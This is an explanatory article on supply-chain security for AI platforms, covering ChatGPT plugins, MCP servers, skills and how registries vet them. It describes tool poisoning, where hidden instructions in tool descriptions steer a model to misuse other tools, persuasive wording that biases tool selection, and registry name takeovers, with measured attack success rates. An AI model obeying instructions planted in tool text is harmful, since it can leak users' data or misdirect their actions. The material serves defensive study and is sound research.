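# Supply-chain security for AI platforms: vetting, sandboxing and permissions for third-party integrations

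## Third-party integrations and the protections carried over from older software

An AI platform is a product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, that runs a large language model and lets outside developers add to what it can do. These additions, called integrations here, include plugins, apps, connectors, MCP servers and skills. An integration might search live flight prices, read a company's documents or run a script on the user's computer. The host is the application that runs the model and connects it to integrations. The model works as an agent when the host lets it act by calling tools, often over many steps.

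Supply-chain security for AI platforms means keeping third-party components from harming the people who install them. App stores, web browsers and code libraries have faced this problem for years, and AI platforms have borrowed most of their protections from them. Those protections were developed for programs, but an integration also includes ordinary language that the model reads and may act on. It is much less clear how the older protections apply to that language.

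### Why platforms admit outside components

A language model on its own can only produce text, based on what it learned in training. OpenAI gave both limits as reasons for opening ChatGPT to outside developers in March 2023. Training data goes out of date and is the same for every user, and instructions in the model's output do nothing until another process carries them out. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) points out, for example, that a model cannot plan a trip without current flight schedules or book a ticket without reaching a travel agency. OpenAI's first twelve partners included Expedia, Slack, Wolfram and the travel search company KAYAK. A platform company could not realistically write and maintain a connection to every airline, shop and database, so it lets the owners of those services write their own.

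The drawback is that strangers' work becomes part of the product. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that its testers had found that plugins, if released without safeguards, could send fraudulent email, misuse the information they received, and carry out prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as though it were an instruction from its user.

### One request, from question to answer

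A ChatGPT plugin consisted of a web server and two files that described it. The manifest gave the plugin's name, purpose, login method and contact address. The API specification listed the server addresses ChatGPT could call, known as endpoints, and the data each one accepted. Iqbal and colleagues reproduced simplified versions of KAYAK's two files from June 2023, which are short enough for a reader to trace a whole request.

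KAYAK's manifest contained two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. Both had the same wording, which began "Search flights, stays & rental cars", but they did not have to match. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the two descriptions differed. A user could therefore decide to enable a plugin based on one description while the model used the other.

Suppose the user wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon in May.

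1. The user finds KAYAK in the plugin store and enables it.
2. ChatGPT places KAYAK's description for the model, and its list of endpoints, in the context, which is all the text the model reads when producing its next output. The user has not asked anything yet.
3. The user asks for flights. The model checks the request against the descriptions of the enabled plugins and selects KAYAK. No fixed rule connects the word "flight" with KAYAK; the choice rests on how the model interprets a sentence that KAYAK wrote.
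4. The model picks an endpoint from its one-line summary ("Search flights on a flight route for certain dates") and fills in the parameters. These have descriptions too. The one for the origin explains that KAYAK will approximate the starting point if the request leaves it out. ChatGPT may also send details that the user never typed, such as a country and state.
5. KAYAK's server runs its own code on its own machines and returns a result.
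6. The result enters the context, and the model turns it into the answer that the user sees.

Nearly all interaction between the user and the plugin went through ChatGPT, with the main exception of logging in to the outside service. None of KAYAK's code ran on the user's computer, but its text entered the model's context twice, once as a description and once as a result. A reviewer could read the description in advance but not the result, because the server generated a new one for each call.

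### Four kinds of integration

Later designs changed where the code runs and how much of the author's text the model is given, and these two changes account for most of the differences in risk.

The plugin store was short-lived, and OpenAI shut plugins down on 9 April 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) attributes this to low adoption, because authors had to know how to write an API specification and a plugin could offer typed calls to a server but could not describe a multi-step procedure. Their successor, GPT Actions, kept almost the same design. The maker of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and reference files, supplies an API specification, and the model uses the descriptions in it to build calls to an outside server. Actions are now being phased out too. OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement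 date for custom GPTs and warns that actions will not transfer automatically to the format that replaces them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) came from a rival company, Anthropic. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as one open standard to replace separate connectors for every data source. Without a shared protocol, developers connecting M hosts to N services may have to write M × N connectors, so ten hosts and fifty services could need 500. With a shared protocol, each host and each service implements the standard once, which makes 60 implementations. The program on the service's side, called an MCP server, gives the host a list of tools, each with a name, a description and typed parameters. The model reads that list much as it read KAYAK's.

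A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run on a company's machines, much like a ChatGPT plugin, or as a process on the user's own computer, often with the same access to files that the user has. The protocol's architecture page specifies that servers should receive only the information they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This principle limits the information that reaches a server, but it doesn't limit the influence of the server's text once the host has put it in the context.

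MCP has spread quickly. In its July 2026 release announcement, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This figure is self-reported, and download counts include repeat and automated installations, so it is better evidence of activity than of the number of users.

Skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, rely the most on natural language. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and a page or more of written instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference files. According to Li and colleagues, skills load in stages. At startup, the host puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. If the model judges a skill relevant to the task,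 it reads the full instructions, and it opens the other files only when the instructions call for them. The host can also run a script without loading its source code into the model's context, in which case the model receives only the output.

Where a skill's scripts run depends on the host. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats local execution with the user's full privileges as the normal case, and for coding agents it often is. Li and colleagues add that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local access in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which now has isolation modes that a user can switch on. Any claim that skills are safe or unsafe to run therefore needs to specify the host.

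The third-party integrations most familiar to ordinary users are the connectors or apps inside chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI added apps from Spotify, Zillow, Canva and others to ChatGPT. A user can call one by name, or ChatGPT can suggest one. The system uses MCP, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Interacts With Multiple Apps Inside Conversations* (2025). Other apps connect ChatGPT to a user's files in Google Drive, SharePoint or GitHub. Each service usually runs its code on its own machines. The model reads the tool descriptions and whatever the app fetches, which may be a document that somebody else wrote. The data an app may receive includes relevant conversation content and, where the settings permit, stored memories, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

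The boundaries between these kinds have since blurred, and one directory listing can now combine a remote service, local code and a page of instructions. Composio's *10 Best ChatGPT Plugins I'm Using in 2026*, a blog post from a company that sells integration software, dates the merger of ChatGPT's app directory into a new Plugin Directory to 9 July 2026. The word "plugin" came back with a different meaning. In OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, it refers to a package that can hold skills, an MCP server or both, along with commands that run automatically at set points in a coding session. Some of these packages include MCP apps that run on the user's own computer.

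Li and colleagues argue that security declined steadily from plugins to skills, and they are persuasive about code. A ChatGPT plugin could do only what its manifest declared, on a server far from the user's files, whereas a skill can direct an agent to do anything the agent is able to do. Li and colleagues also credit plugins with keeping instructions separate from data, which seems generous. The KAYAK plugin's descriptions and results reached the model as plain text, and OpenAI's testers had managed prompt injection through plugins before launch, though only with safeguards off. Plugins were already vulnerable to injected instructions, and later designs increased the harm those instructions could cause.

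### The software supply chain and six protections

A software supply chain consists of the people who write a piece of software, the outside code they build on, the tools that package it, the registry that distributes it and the channel that delivers its updates. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with one of these stages to reach everyone further along. The best-known code registries are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. A developer who installs one package from either may also receive dozens of others that it depends on, most of them written by people the developer has never heard of.

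Six protections recur in what follows. Each had a working life in older software first.

| Protection | What it does | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A person examines the component before the registry lists it. | Apple has reviewed iPhone apps before listing them since its App Store opened in 2008. |
| Scanning | A program searches the component for known bad patterns, or runs it and records its behaviour. | In 2012 Google disclosed Bouncer, a service that ran Android apps on Google's servers to look for hidden behaviour. |
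| Signing | The publisher attaches a cryptographic signature, so that anyone can check which key released the file and whether it has changed since. | Android rejects an app update if its signature does not fit that of the installed version. |
| Pinning | The installer accepts one exact version, usually identified by a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the contents). | npm's lockfile records the version and hash of each package in a project. |
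| Sandboxing | The system enforces a boundary on the files, network addresses and system functions that a program can reach. | Chrome, from its release in 2008, ran the code of web pages in processes with little access to the rest of the computer. |
| Permissions | The component declares the access it wants, and the user or an administrator grants or refuses it. | Browser extensions list the sites and functions they need, and the browser warns the user about sensitive ones. |

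Permissions serve an older principle, least privilege, according to which a component should have only the access its task needs.

*Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security by Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), describes how npm, PyPI and the browser extension stores first grew by being open to everyone, until abuse pushed them towards stronger signing, publisher checks and reputation systems. AI platforms could draw on that history, and OpenAI's 2023 plugin rules reflect some of it. Iqbal and colleagues record that OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, as an app store does. It also limited each plugin's traffic to the plugin's own root domain, much as a browser would, and promised to remove any plugin that changed after approval, a blunt form of pinning.

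Li and colleagues describe a mandatory review process with automated and human checks. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined 268 plugins while the store was open, thought the review frail and the rules insufficient, and suspected that OpenAI did not fully enforce them. Their evidence on enforcement was partly anecdotal, but they had examined plugins that had passed the review. The rule about changes no longer applies in its old form. According to the submission guide for today's directory, OpenAI automatically picks up later changes to a plugin's MCP server, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks.

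### Who is involved, and three ways it goes wrong

Five parties are involved in any request like the one to KAYAK. The developer writes and maintains the integration and, if it is a remote service, runs the server. The registry lists the integration. The host connects it, handles log-ins and relays messages. The user chooses what to install and what to ask for. The model is the fifth party, although it can't be held accountable, because its output determines which integration runs and what data goes to it. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI ran both the host and the registry for ChatGPT plugins, while the two large skill registries that Liu and colleagues studied collected their listings by crawling public code repositories and vetted none of them.

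Iqbal and colleagues assume no trust between the parties they study, which is a sensible starting point, but it also helps to know what kind of developer each protection is meant for.

A malicious developer publishes something harmful on purpose. Liu and colleagues show a skill that is presented as a calculator but contains code giving an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The campaign that filled the ClawHub skill marketplace with malware in early 2026 did the same on a large scale. An honest developer can also be compromised. An attacker who steals a password or takes over an account can publish a new version under a trusted name and reach everyone who already has the software installed. In October 2021, an attacker hijacked the npm account behind ua-parser-js, a package with millions of downloads a week, and released versions that stole passwords and mined cryptocurrency. A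 careless developer means no harm but introduces a vulnerability. Iqbal and colleagues stress that many of the risks they found in plugins could have come from bugs, poor security habits or badly defined interfaces. Tools that a model selects by their descriptions allow a new kind of carelessness, because loose wording can lead the model to call a tool when it should not.

Counts of "dangerous" integrations mean little unless they distinguish malicious code from mistakes. A scan of 42,447 skills, cited by Li and colleagues, found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Liu and colleagues object that such scans cannot tell an attack from a mistake, or show that the suspicious code ever runs. They searched 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that the search flagged, and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157, or about one in 630 of the total. That figure is a minimum because they did not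 run the rest, but the large difference between the two rates still suggests that most of what the scans flag is careless mistakes or false alarms.

Signing, pinning and sandboxing protect against different threats. Signing catches an impostor who lacks the developer's key, but a malicious developer can still sign malware. Pinning blocks new versions, so it keeps out one published by an account thief but also keeps a careless developer's bug in place after the fix is released. A sandbox limits the damage from impostors, malicious developers and careless ones, provided that the damage comes from code running inside it. Some attacks require no fault on the developer's part. For example, an honest, well-made email connector can fetch a message in which a stranger has written instructions for the model.

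These protections carry over only partly when a component includes natural-language text. Signing and pinning should still work for text stored in a file, since it can be hashed just as a program can, but they are less useful when a remote server writes new text for each call. Review and scanning depend on predicting what a component will do from its contents, which is difficult but often possible with code. Text is harder to assess because its effect depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else is in the context. Li and colleagues note that no inspection of a skill can cover everything its text might bring about across all the requests a user could make. Sandboxes and permissions restrict the integration, but an instruction in a tool's description doesn't need the integration's own access if the model, on reading it, uses access the user has already given to something else.

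## How text supplied by an integration steers the model

A model has to read the developer's description of an integration before using it. The description explains what the integration does, but it also affects what the model does next. A harmful description can therefore cause damage even if none of the integration's code runs.

### Documentation that the model acts on

In ordinary software, a programmer reads a library's manual and then writes the code that calls the library. A mistake in the manual can mislead the programmer, but the computer runs only the code. On an AI platform, the model reads the manual and makes the call, often within seconds of the user's request, with no programmer in between.

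The description also shares the context with the system prompt, the user's request and every other connected tool's description. Hosts label these parts, and AI companies train their models to give some parts more weight than others. The labels make certain outputs more likely, but a sentence in one part can still affect how the model handles another.

Iqbal and colleagues consider the ambiguity of natural language one reason these platforms are harder to secure than phones or smart-home devices. A conventional application defines its functions in a programming language, which leaves little room for interpretation. A model can interpret a plugin's natural-language description too broadly or too narrowly, and the right interpretation may depend on what the user is doing. For example, an instruction about how to phrase answers might be reasonable while the user is working with the plugin but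 unwelcome at any other time.

One of their examples is Tira, an online beauty shop that had a ChatGPT plugin. The description shown to users mentioned beauty products, but the one given to the model described a search of Tira's marketplace without mentioning what it sold. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about groceries, it sent the request to Tira. The omission may just have been loose drafting, but a user who had read the store listing could not have predicted the result.

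Text meant to protect users is just as unreliable. The developer of a plugin called Magic had written that ChatGPT did not need to ask for personal information such as names and email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, then brought Magic into the conversation and asked for help arranging travel. ChatGPT passed all of these details to the plugin. The developer's instruction covered asking for personal information but not sharing information that ChatGPT already had.

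The model sometimes reads text that a person can't see. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes descriptions that contain invisible characters or instructions that the user interface doesn't show.

### The risks found in ChatGPT plugins

Iqbal and colleagues made an early attempt to look for these problems across a whole plugin store. They downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins listed on 6 June 2023, used a program to fetch the API specifications from the developers' servers, and added a few plugins from later dates. They finished the analysis on 31 July.

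They began with a list of attacks that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, keeping those that seemed possible given what plugins, users and the platform could each do. They then looked for new attacks that the platform's design might allow. Next they read the plugins' files by hand, noting what each plugin did, what data it collected and whether it required a linked account. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the relevant feature. They added to the list when a plugin revealed a new attack, and revised it when an attack proved infeasible.

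The resulting taxonomy groups attacks by the two parties involved, either of which may be the attacker. For example, a plugin might harvest a user's data, a user might overload a plugin's server, or the platform might answer requests that the user meant for a plugin.

| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins showing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's machine | 2 |
| | Take over the user's account on another service | 27 |
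| | Harvest the user's data | 35 |
| | Benefit partner plugins | none listed |
| | Manipulate the user | 37 |
| | Refuse service to the user | 2 |
| | Overload the plugin (by users) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model or the session | 6 |
| | Divert or invent a plugin's answers (by the platform) | 1 |
| | Steal the plugin's data (by the platform) | none listed |
| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
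| | Refuse service to the platform | none listed |
| | Overload the plugin (by the platform) | none listed |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Alter what another plugin receives | 2 |

These figures count plugins with a risky capability, whether or not anyone used it. The researchers also warn that a risk is not proof of malice. Because one plugin can have several risks, adding up the rows would not give the number of risky plugins. The counts are most useful for seeing which problems were common. Problems between users and plugins were the most frequent, and many, such as requiring an account or asking for more data than necessary, would be familiar from phone apps. The six plugins that could take over a session and the 26 instances of captured requests are more closely tied to how the model reads text.

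The clearest session takeover involved AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings. Its developer had included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English, probably to get English product listings. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered an Urdu question in English and continued in English for the rest of the session, although it never called the plugin. The instruction did little harm here, but it shows that a plugin's text could change the conversation without the plugin being called.

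Expedia's plugin description included an instruction for ChatGPT to use the plugin for "ANY user's travel-related queries". The researchers installed it alongside plugins from two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel. ChatGPT used Expedia's plugin each time without asking the user which service to use. The researchers did not repeat the test with a neutral Expedia description, so some of the preference may have come from the model's existing information about a famous brand.

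The researchers borrow the word "squatting" from the practice of registering a web address that resembles someone else's. Two plugins, Upskillr and Scraper, each appeared in the store twice, with identical names and files but different developers. One copy of Upskillr clearly matched the business of the company it was named after. The other came from an unrelated domain, and its server did not respond, so the researchers could not tell whether its developer meant harm.

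Other plugins captured requests without copying a name. Lexi Shopper's description mentioned Amazon, and ChatGPT sent it questions about Amazon products even when the user hadn't asked for a third-party service. The researchers also enabled Tira together with Jio, a third-party shopping plugin that also covered Tira's shop. When they asked specifically to shop at Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. A registry can find exact duplicates by comparing files, but a plugin with its own name and a legitimate reason to mention Amazon is much harder to exclude.

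OpenAI thanked the researchers for their report but said the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that they put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. At least one plugin developer had also reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI did not. The two sides may partly have meant different things by risk. A user who asks a question in Urdu and gets a reply in English has lost control of the conversation to the developer of a plugin they are not using, even though nobody has broken into OpenAI's servers.

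### Instructions hidden in a description

AMZPRO's instruction was probably well meant, and anyone who opened the manifest could see it. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described a deliberate version in MCP servers, where an attacker puts a prompt injection in a tool's description, and called it tool poisoning.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. The researchers took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and built test cases by adding one poisoned tool to a server's ordinary list. They gave the model the full list and a harmless request, such as creating a file, and recorded the calls it tried to make. An attack succeeded if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction, so the poisoned tool never had to run. The paper reports 1,348 cases in its text, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

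In the simplest type of case, the poisoned tool's description tied the instruction to the tool's own function. The user might ask for the time, and the description of a time-telling tool would require the model to read a private file first. In the other two types, the user asked for a task that a different tool handled, and the poisoned tool's description set a general rule that either added an extra action or changed the details of the requested action. The table gives success rates for some of the 20 model settings that the researchers tested. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts.

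| Model | Instruction attached to the poisoned tool's function | Rule that adds an action by another tool | Rule that alters another tool's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 43.6% | 56.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.9% | 47.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 43.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.9% | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 47.7% | 42.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 13.6% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
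| Mistral | 1.8% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

The attack's average success rate across all settings and wordings was 36.5%. This probably understates how often the text influenced the model. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. These cases counted as failures because the attack was meant to go unnoticed, though a user would hardly consider them safe.

Malicious commands copied from InjecAgent, an older test that places them in a tool's results, had almost no effect in tool descriptions. They succeeded 0.1% of the time on Qwen3-8b with reasoning, compared with 41.8% for the purpose-built cases. A command in a result arrives just as the model is deciding what to do next, whereas a description sits among many others from the start. The instructions that worked in descriptions resembled ordinary rules for using a tool, saying when to do something and why, which makes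 them harder to tell from real documentation. A model's score on a test of poisoned results is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle poisoned descriptions.

### One tool's text changing how another is used

The last two columns of the table show cross-tool influence, in which one integration's text changes how the model uses another. Suppose a user has connected a trusted email service and a little-known tool from another developer. The little-known tool's description contains a rule about all outgoing email. When the user asks the model to email a colleague, the model correctly calls the trusted service but, because of that rule, addresses the message to someone else.

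In the tests by Wang and colleagues, changing the details of a call in this way was the most effective type of attack, with an average success rate of 46.7%. Getting the model to take an additional, unrelated action through another tool worked 26.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model has more trouble recognising an altered call as wrong because the user did ask for an email and the model is sending one. A person glancing at the conversation would presumably have the same difficulty, because they would see the expected tool running at the expected moment.

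Results from a smaller set of tests point in the same direction. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports that descriptions intended to change the behaviour of harmless tools succeeded more than 70% of the time, though with only ten runs per case.

Cross-tool influence makes it hard to judge an integration on its own. A tool's description can direct the model to use whatever else the user has connected, even if the tool looks harmless by the usual standards because it has no permissions, network access or working code. Whether it leaks documents may therefore depend on the user's other integrations. Restricting what the poisoned tool can reach does not help when another integration, such as an email service, sends the documents. Preventing one integration's text from influencing the model's decisions about using another would address the cause more directly.

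### Wording that wins the choice between tools

Developers can also use a tool's description to win business. When several tools fit a request, the model chooses between them largely from the descriptions their developers wrote. The developer of the chosen tool gains traffic, and perhaps the user's data. Developers can do this without breaking any rules, and Expedia's description is an early example.

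*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that adding one sentence to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as an identical tool without the sentence. The sentence called the tool the most effective for its purpose and recommended using it whenever possible. *ToolTweak* (2025) describes an automated method that raised a tool's share of selections from around 20% to as much as 81% by repeatedly revising its name and description.

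Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, ran a similar test on skills. They made four altered copies of each of 100 popular skills from the ClawHub marketplace, covering email, travel, tax, health and prompt writing. Each copy's description had one extra sentence that praised the skill, told the agent to choose it, or said it was well maintained or secure. An agent then received a realistic request and chose between the original and a copy. Five requests per skill gave 2,000 trials for each of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B). The agents chose the altered copy in 77.6% of trials, and every model did so more than half the time.

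The paper describes the pairs as differing only in that sentence, but the altered copies in its printed examples also have "-pro" added to their names, and its sample trial lists the altered copy first. Either detail could have raised the figure, and the order matters more than it might seem.

In the main experiments of *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools for the same request. Wang controlled for order and name by running every trial in both orders and swapping the tools' names between variants. When the listings were identical, both models chose the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. With order balanced, adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised GPT-5.4-nano's selection of that tool from 53% to 96% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 47% to 90%. The praise consisted of phrases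 such as "world-class" and claims of popularity, with no facts. A checkable specification increased selection no more than a single superlative did.

He also tested whether praise could make a model choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Neither model ever chose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, however much it was praised. Praise often worked when the problem was a numeric limit. The smaller model chose a tool whose limit was too low in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. The worst result was in file handling, where the task involved a 300 MB file and one tool accepted 5 MB and the other 2 GB. The model chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and 80% with it.

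These results are provisional. Wang fixed his main hypotheses and analysis in advance, but recorded them in his own repository rather than with an outside registry. He added the split between regional and numerical limits later, and two independent raters had yet to check that the praise contained no factual claims. The effect of combined praise held up on three subjects that he had set aside until the end, at 35 points for the smaller model and 31 for the larger, but no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect there.

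Wang points out that each developer also gains commercially by adding praise, whatever the others do. If they all add it, their shares even out again and the descriptions are worse. Honest developers have almost as much reason to add praise as dishonest ones. Wang therefore suggests that registries publish limits as separate fields and withhold sales text from the model. For numerical limits, this raised the smaller model's correct choices from 49% to 88%, mostly by weakening the effect of praise. He did not test verification of the fields, which would still be necessary because a developer can enter a false number as easily as praise.

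### Whether better training would be enough

Training can make models less susceptible to such text, but even the most resistant model in one comparison still favoured promoted tools. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), summarising earlier measurements, reports that vulnerability varies significantly between models and hardly at all between the software frameworks that run them. In an exploratory comparison of five models by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least swayed by sales language, choosing the promoted listing 68% of the time, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3. When five tools competed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the promoted one in 47% of trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Three other models chose it every time.

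The tool-poisoning rates are also out of date, because Wang and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well resist the same cases. The reasons the attacks failed matter more for the argument. When they failed, it was rarely because the model had identified the instruction as malicious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. In the most common failure, the model carried out the user's request as if the instruction were not there. Turning on reasoning raised the attacks' success rate by between 22 and 35 points for all four sizes of Qwen3. The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. Their evidence on reasoning is consistent, but their evidence on size is mixed, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one and the largest was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

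Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance also depended on how the instruction was introduced. Putting a conspicuous tag in front of it that marked the text as important cut the success rate for altered calls from 47.7% to 6.4%. An opening that told the model to disregard earlier instructions instead raised the rate from 47.7% to 53.7%. The model may have learned to distrust a particular style of attack without learning the more general rule that a tool's description has no authority over other tools.

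That general rule is hard to teach, because models need to follow descriptions in order to use tools at all. A calendar tool may legitimately require the model to check the user's time zone first, which could mean calling another tool, and an email tool may legitimately require a certain format for addresses. A model that ignored every instruction in a description would make frequent mistakes, but one that followed them all would be easy to hijack. The model should follow only the instructions the user would want it to follow, and it has to guess which those are from the same context that contains the attacker's text. When a description merely praises its tool, there is no forbidden action for the model to refuse.

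Warnings have a similar weakness, because their effect varies by model. Wang added a note to the system prompt saying that some tools came from commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 12 points less likely to choose the promoted tool, but the other four models barely changed. *Weighing the Envelope* cites a study in which the same defensive rewording of a prompt helped with some models and backfired with others. A company that changes models would therefore have to test its warnings again.

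A real attacker may also exceed a low success rate measured in a test by choosing different wording from the tester's. In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworked the cases in which the poisoned tool's text causes an extra action by another tool. Success on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 44.8% to 78.4%, while on Gemini 2.5 Flash it hardly changed, from 46.0% to 47.6%. Their biggest gain, on GPT-3.5-turbo, is difficult to interpret because they measured 48.2% for the original cases, whereas the *MCPTox* paper had reported 1.2% for the same type of case on the same model. This discrepancy is another reason not to treat any single rate as a property of the model.

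An attack that rarely works can still be worthwhile at scale, because the attacker loses very little from each failure and a single success may expose a password. If a model follows a poisoned description only 1% of the time, and 10,000 people install the tool and make one relevant request each, the attacker can expect about 100 successes. For one person who makes 200 relevant requests, the chance of at least one success is about 87% if the attempts are independent. They may not be, since a given wording might always work on one kind of request and never on another, but an attacker can find that out by testing.

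If a sandbox blocks all network addresses except one, a program inside it cannot reach the others, however an integration's description is worded. Enforced boundaries like this still fail when they have bugs or people configure them badly, but the owner can state in advance what a boundary forbids, check that it does, and fix a flaw for every user at once. A model's trained tendency to ignore bad instructions can't be checked against a rule in this way. Testers can only measure how often it works against the attacks they thought to try.

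Lower attack success rates are still useful, because a model that resists 99% of attempts allows far fewer incidents than one that resists 60%. Against inflated advertising, a large reduction may be enough. Where one successful attack could empty an inbox or reveal a key, the system also needs a control that limits the damage regardless of how the model interprets the text.

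## How registries admit, rank and remove integrations

A registry can reject a harmful integration before any model reads its text. To do that, its operators need to know who is publishing the integration, whether the publisher controls the address it runs from, and whether its contents follow the rules. After listing an integration, they also decide how prominently it appears and how to handle complaints about it.

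Four registries admit, rank and remove integrations very differently. The ChatGPT app directory, which OpenAI now calls the plugin directory, serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Anthropic's Connectors Directory serves its Claude products. The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, holds descriptions of MCP servers rather than their code, and other registries can build on its entries. ClawHub distributes skills and plugins for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers.

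These registries check whether developers comply with some rules and rely on developers' promises for the others. Checks can keep out a developer who lies. A false promise gives the registry grounds to remove the integration, but only after somebody discovers the lie.

### Who is publishing, and from what address

OpenAI has the strictest entry requirements of the four. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, developers must verify a personal or business identity before submitting, and OpenAI rejects any plugin published under an unverified name. *Upload and submit your plugin* also requires developers of plugins with a remote MCP server to prove that they control the server's domain. OpenAI issues a token, which the developer must place at a fixed location on the server's hostname or an eligible parent domain for OpenAI to read. This prevents people from listing a server they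 don't control, such as a bank's, as their own.

The directory policy that Anthropic (2026) published in April requires developers to verify that they own or control every domain and endpoint their software connects to, but Anthropic does not ask them to prove it. Its reviewers consider whose services a connector calls, and Anthropic expects the server's domain to match the service. This may expose a clumsy impostor, but it is weaker than a test that only the domain's owner can pass.

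The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the name a server is published under. According to the Model Context Protocol project's publishing guide, a developer who logs in through GitHub as "alice" can publish under names that begin with io.github.alice. For a name based on example.com, the developer must put a cryptographic key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. Previously, any member could have published or overwritten servers under that name.

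None of this covers the address of a remote server. The Model Context Protocol project warns in its guidance on remote servers that the registry doesn't check that a server named com.example/weather runs on example.com. Several publishers can also list the same address under different names. A company's domain in a server's name shows that whoever controls that domain wrote the entry, but users still have to look at the address to see where their data will go.

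ClawHub requires only a GitHub account that is at least a week old. The waiting period slows down someone who creates accounts in bulk, but it doesn't verify their identity, and an attacker can create the accounts in advance.

Verifying developers' identities mainly makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new name, and gives users and investigators someone to contact. It doesn't show that a developer is honest, and it offers little protection when an attacker takes over a verified developer's account.

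### Addresses that change hands after listing

A check made at submission can also go out of date. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) measured how many listed servers a stranger could take over because the registry's listings did not reflect changes of ownership. The study collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in late June and early July 2025, before the official MCP Registry opened.

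Four of the six (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) are indexes, which show a server's name and description and link to files stored elsewhere. More than 99% of those links led to GitHub. The other two, Smithery and npm, store files themselves. An index depends on GitHub account names staying with the same people, but those names sometimes pass to someone else.

When a developer deletes a GitHub account, anyone can register its name after 90 days. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links across the four indexes and checked whether each GitHub account still existed. In 212 cases it did not, so a stranger could register the name and recreate the missing repository, and the unchanged listing would then point to the stranger's server.

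Renamed accounts create a similar vulnerability that is harder to notice. GitHub redirects links from the old name to the new one, so the listing keeps working. But if someone else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the same name as the original, GitHub stops redirecting and the listing leads to that person's files. Li and Gao found 304 listings exposed in this way. In 139 of these cases, the developer had resubmitted the server under the new account name, but the vulnerable listing remained beside the current one.

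The researchers identified 516 openings for a takeover but did not register any of these names themselves. The cases amount to only about 1% of the servers in the four indexes, and some may involve the same server listed twice. But an attacker can find the openings with automated queries, as the researchers did, and needs only one affected server that people still install.

Some developers accidentally published their GitHub tokens, which work like passwords, on the mcp.so registry. The registry lets developers display a sample configuration, and its template includes a space for a token. Among 5,659 configurations, Li and Gao found nine developers' tokens, five of them still valid. Anyone who copied a valid token could have edited its owner's public repositories. The researchers told mcp.so and received no reply, but when they collected the data again, only one token remained, and it had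 expired.

Developers usually mark an npm package as an MCP server by adding "mcp" or "mcp-server" to its name. There is no agreed form, so an impostor can take a known name and add a different ending. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in these additions, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. This is weak evidence of impersonation, since two honest developers who write a connector for the same service may well choose such names independently, but it shows that a user can't tell which package is official from its name.

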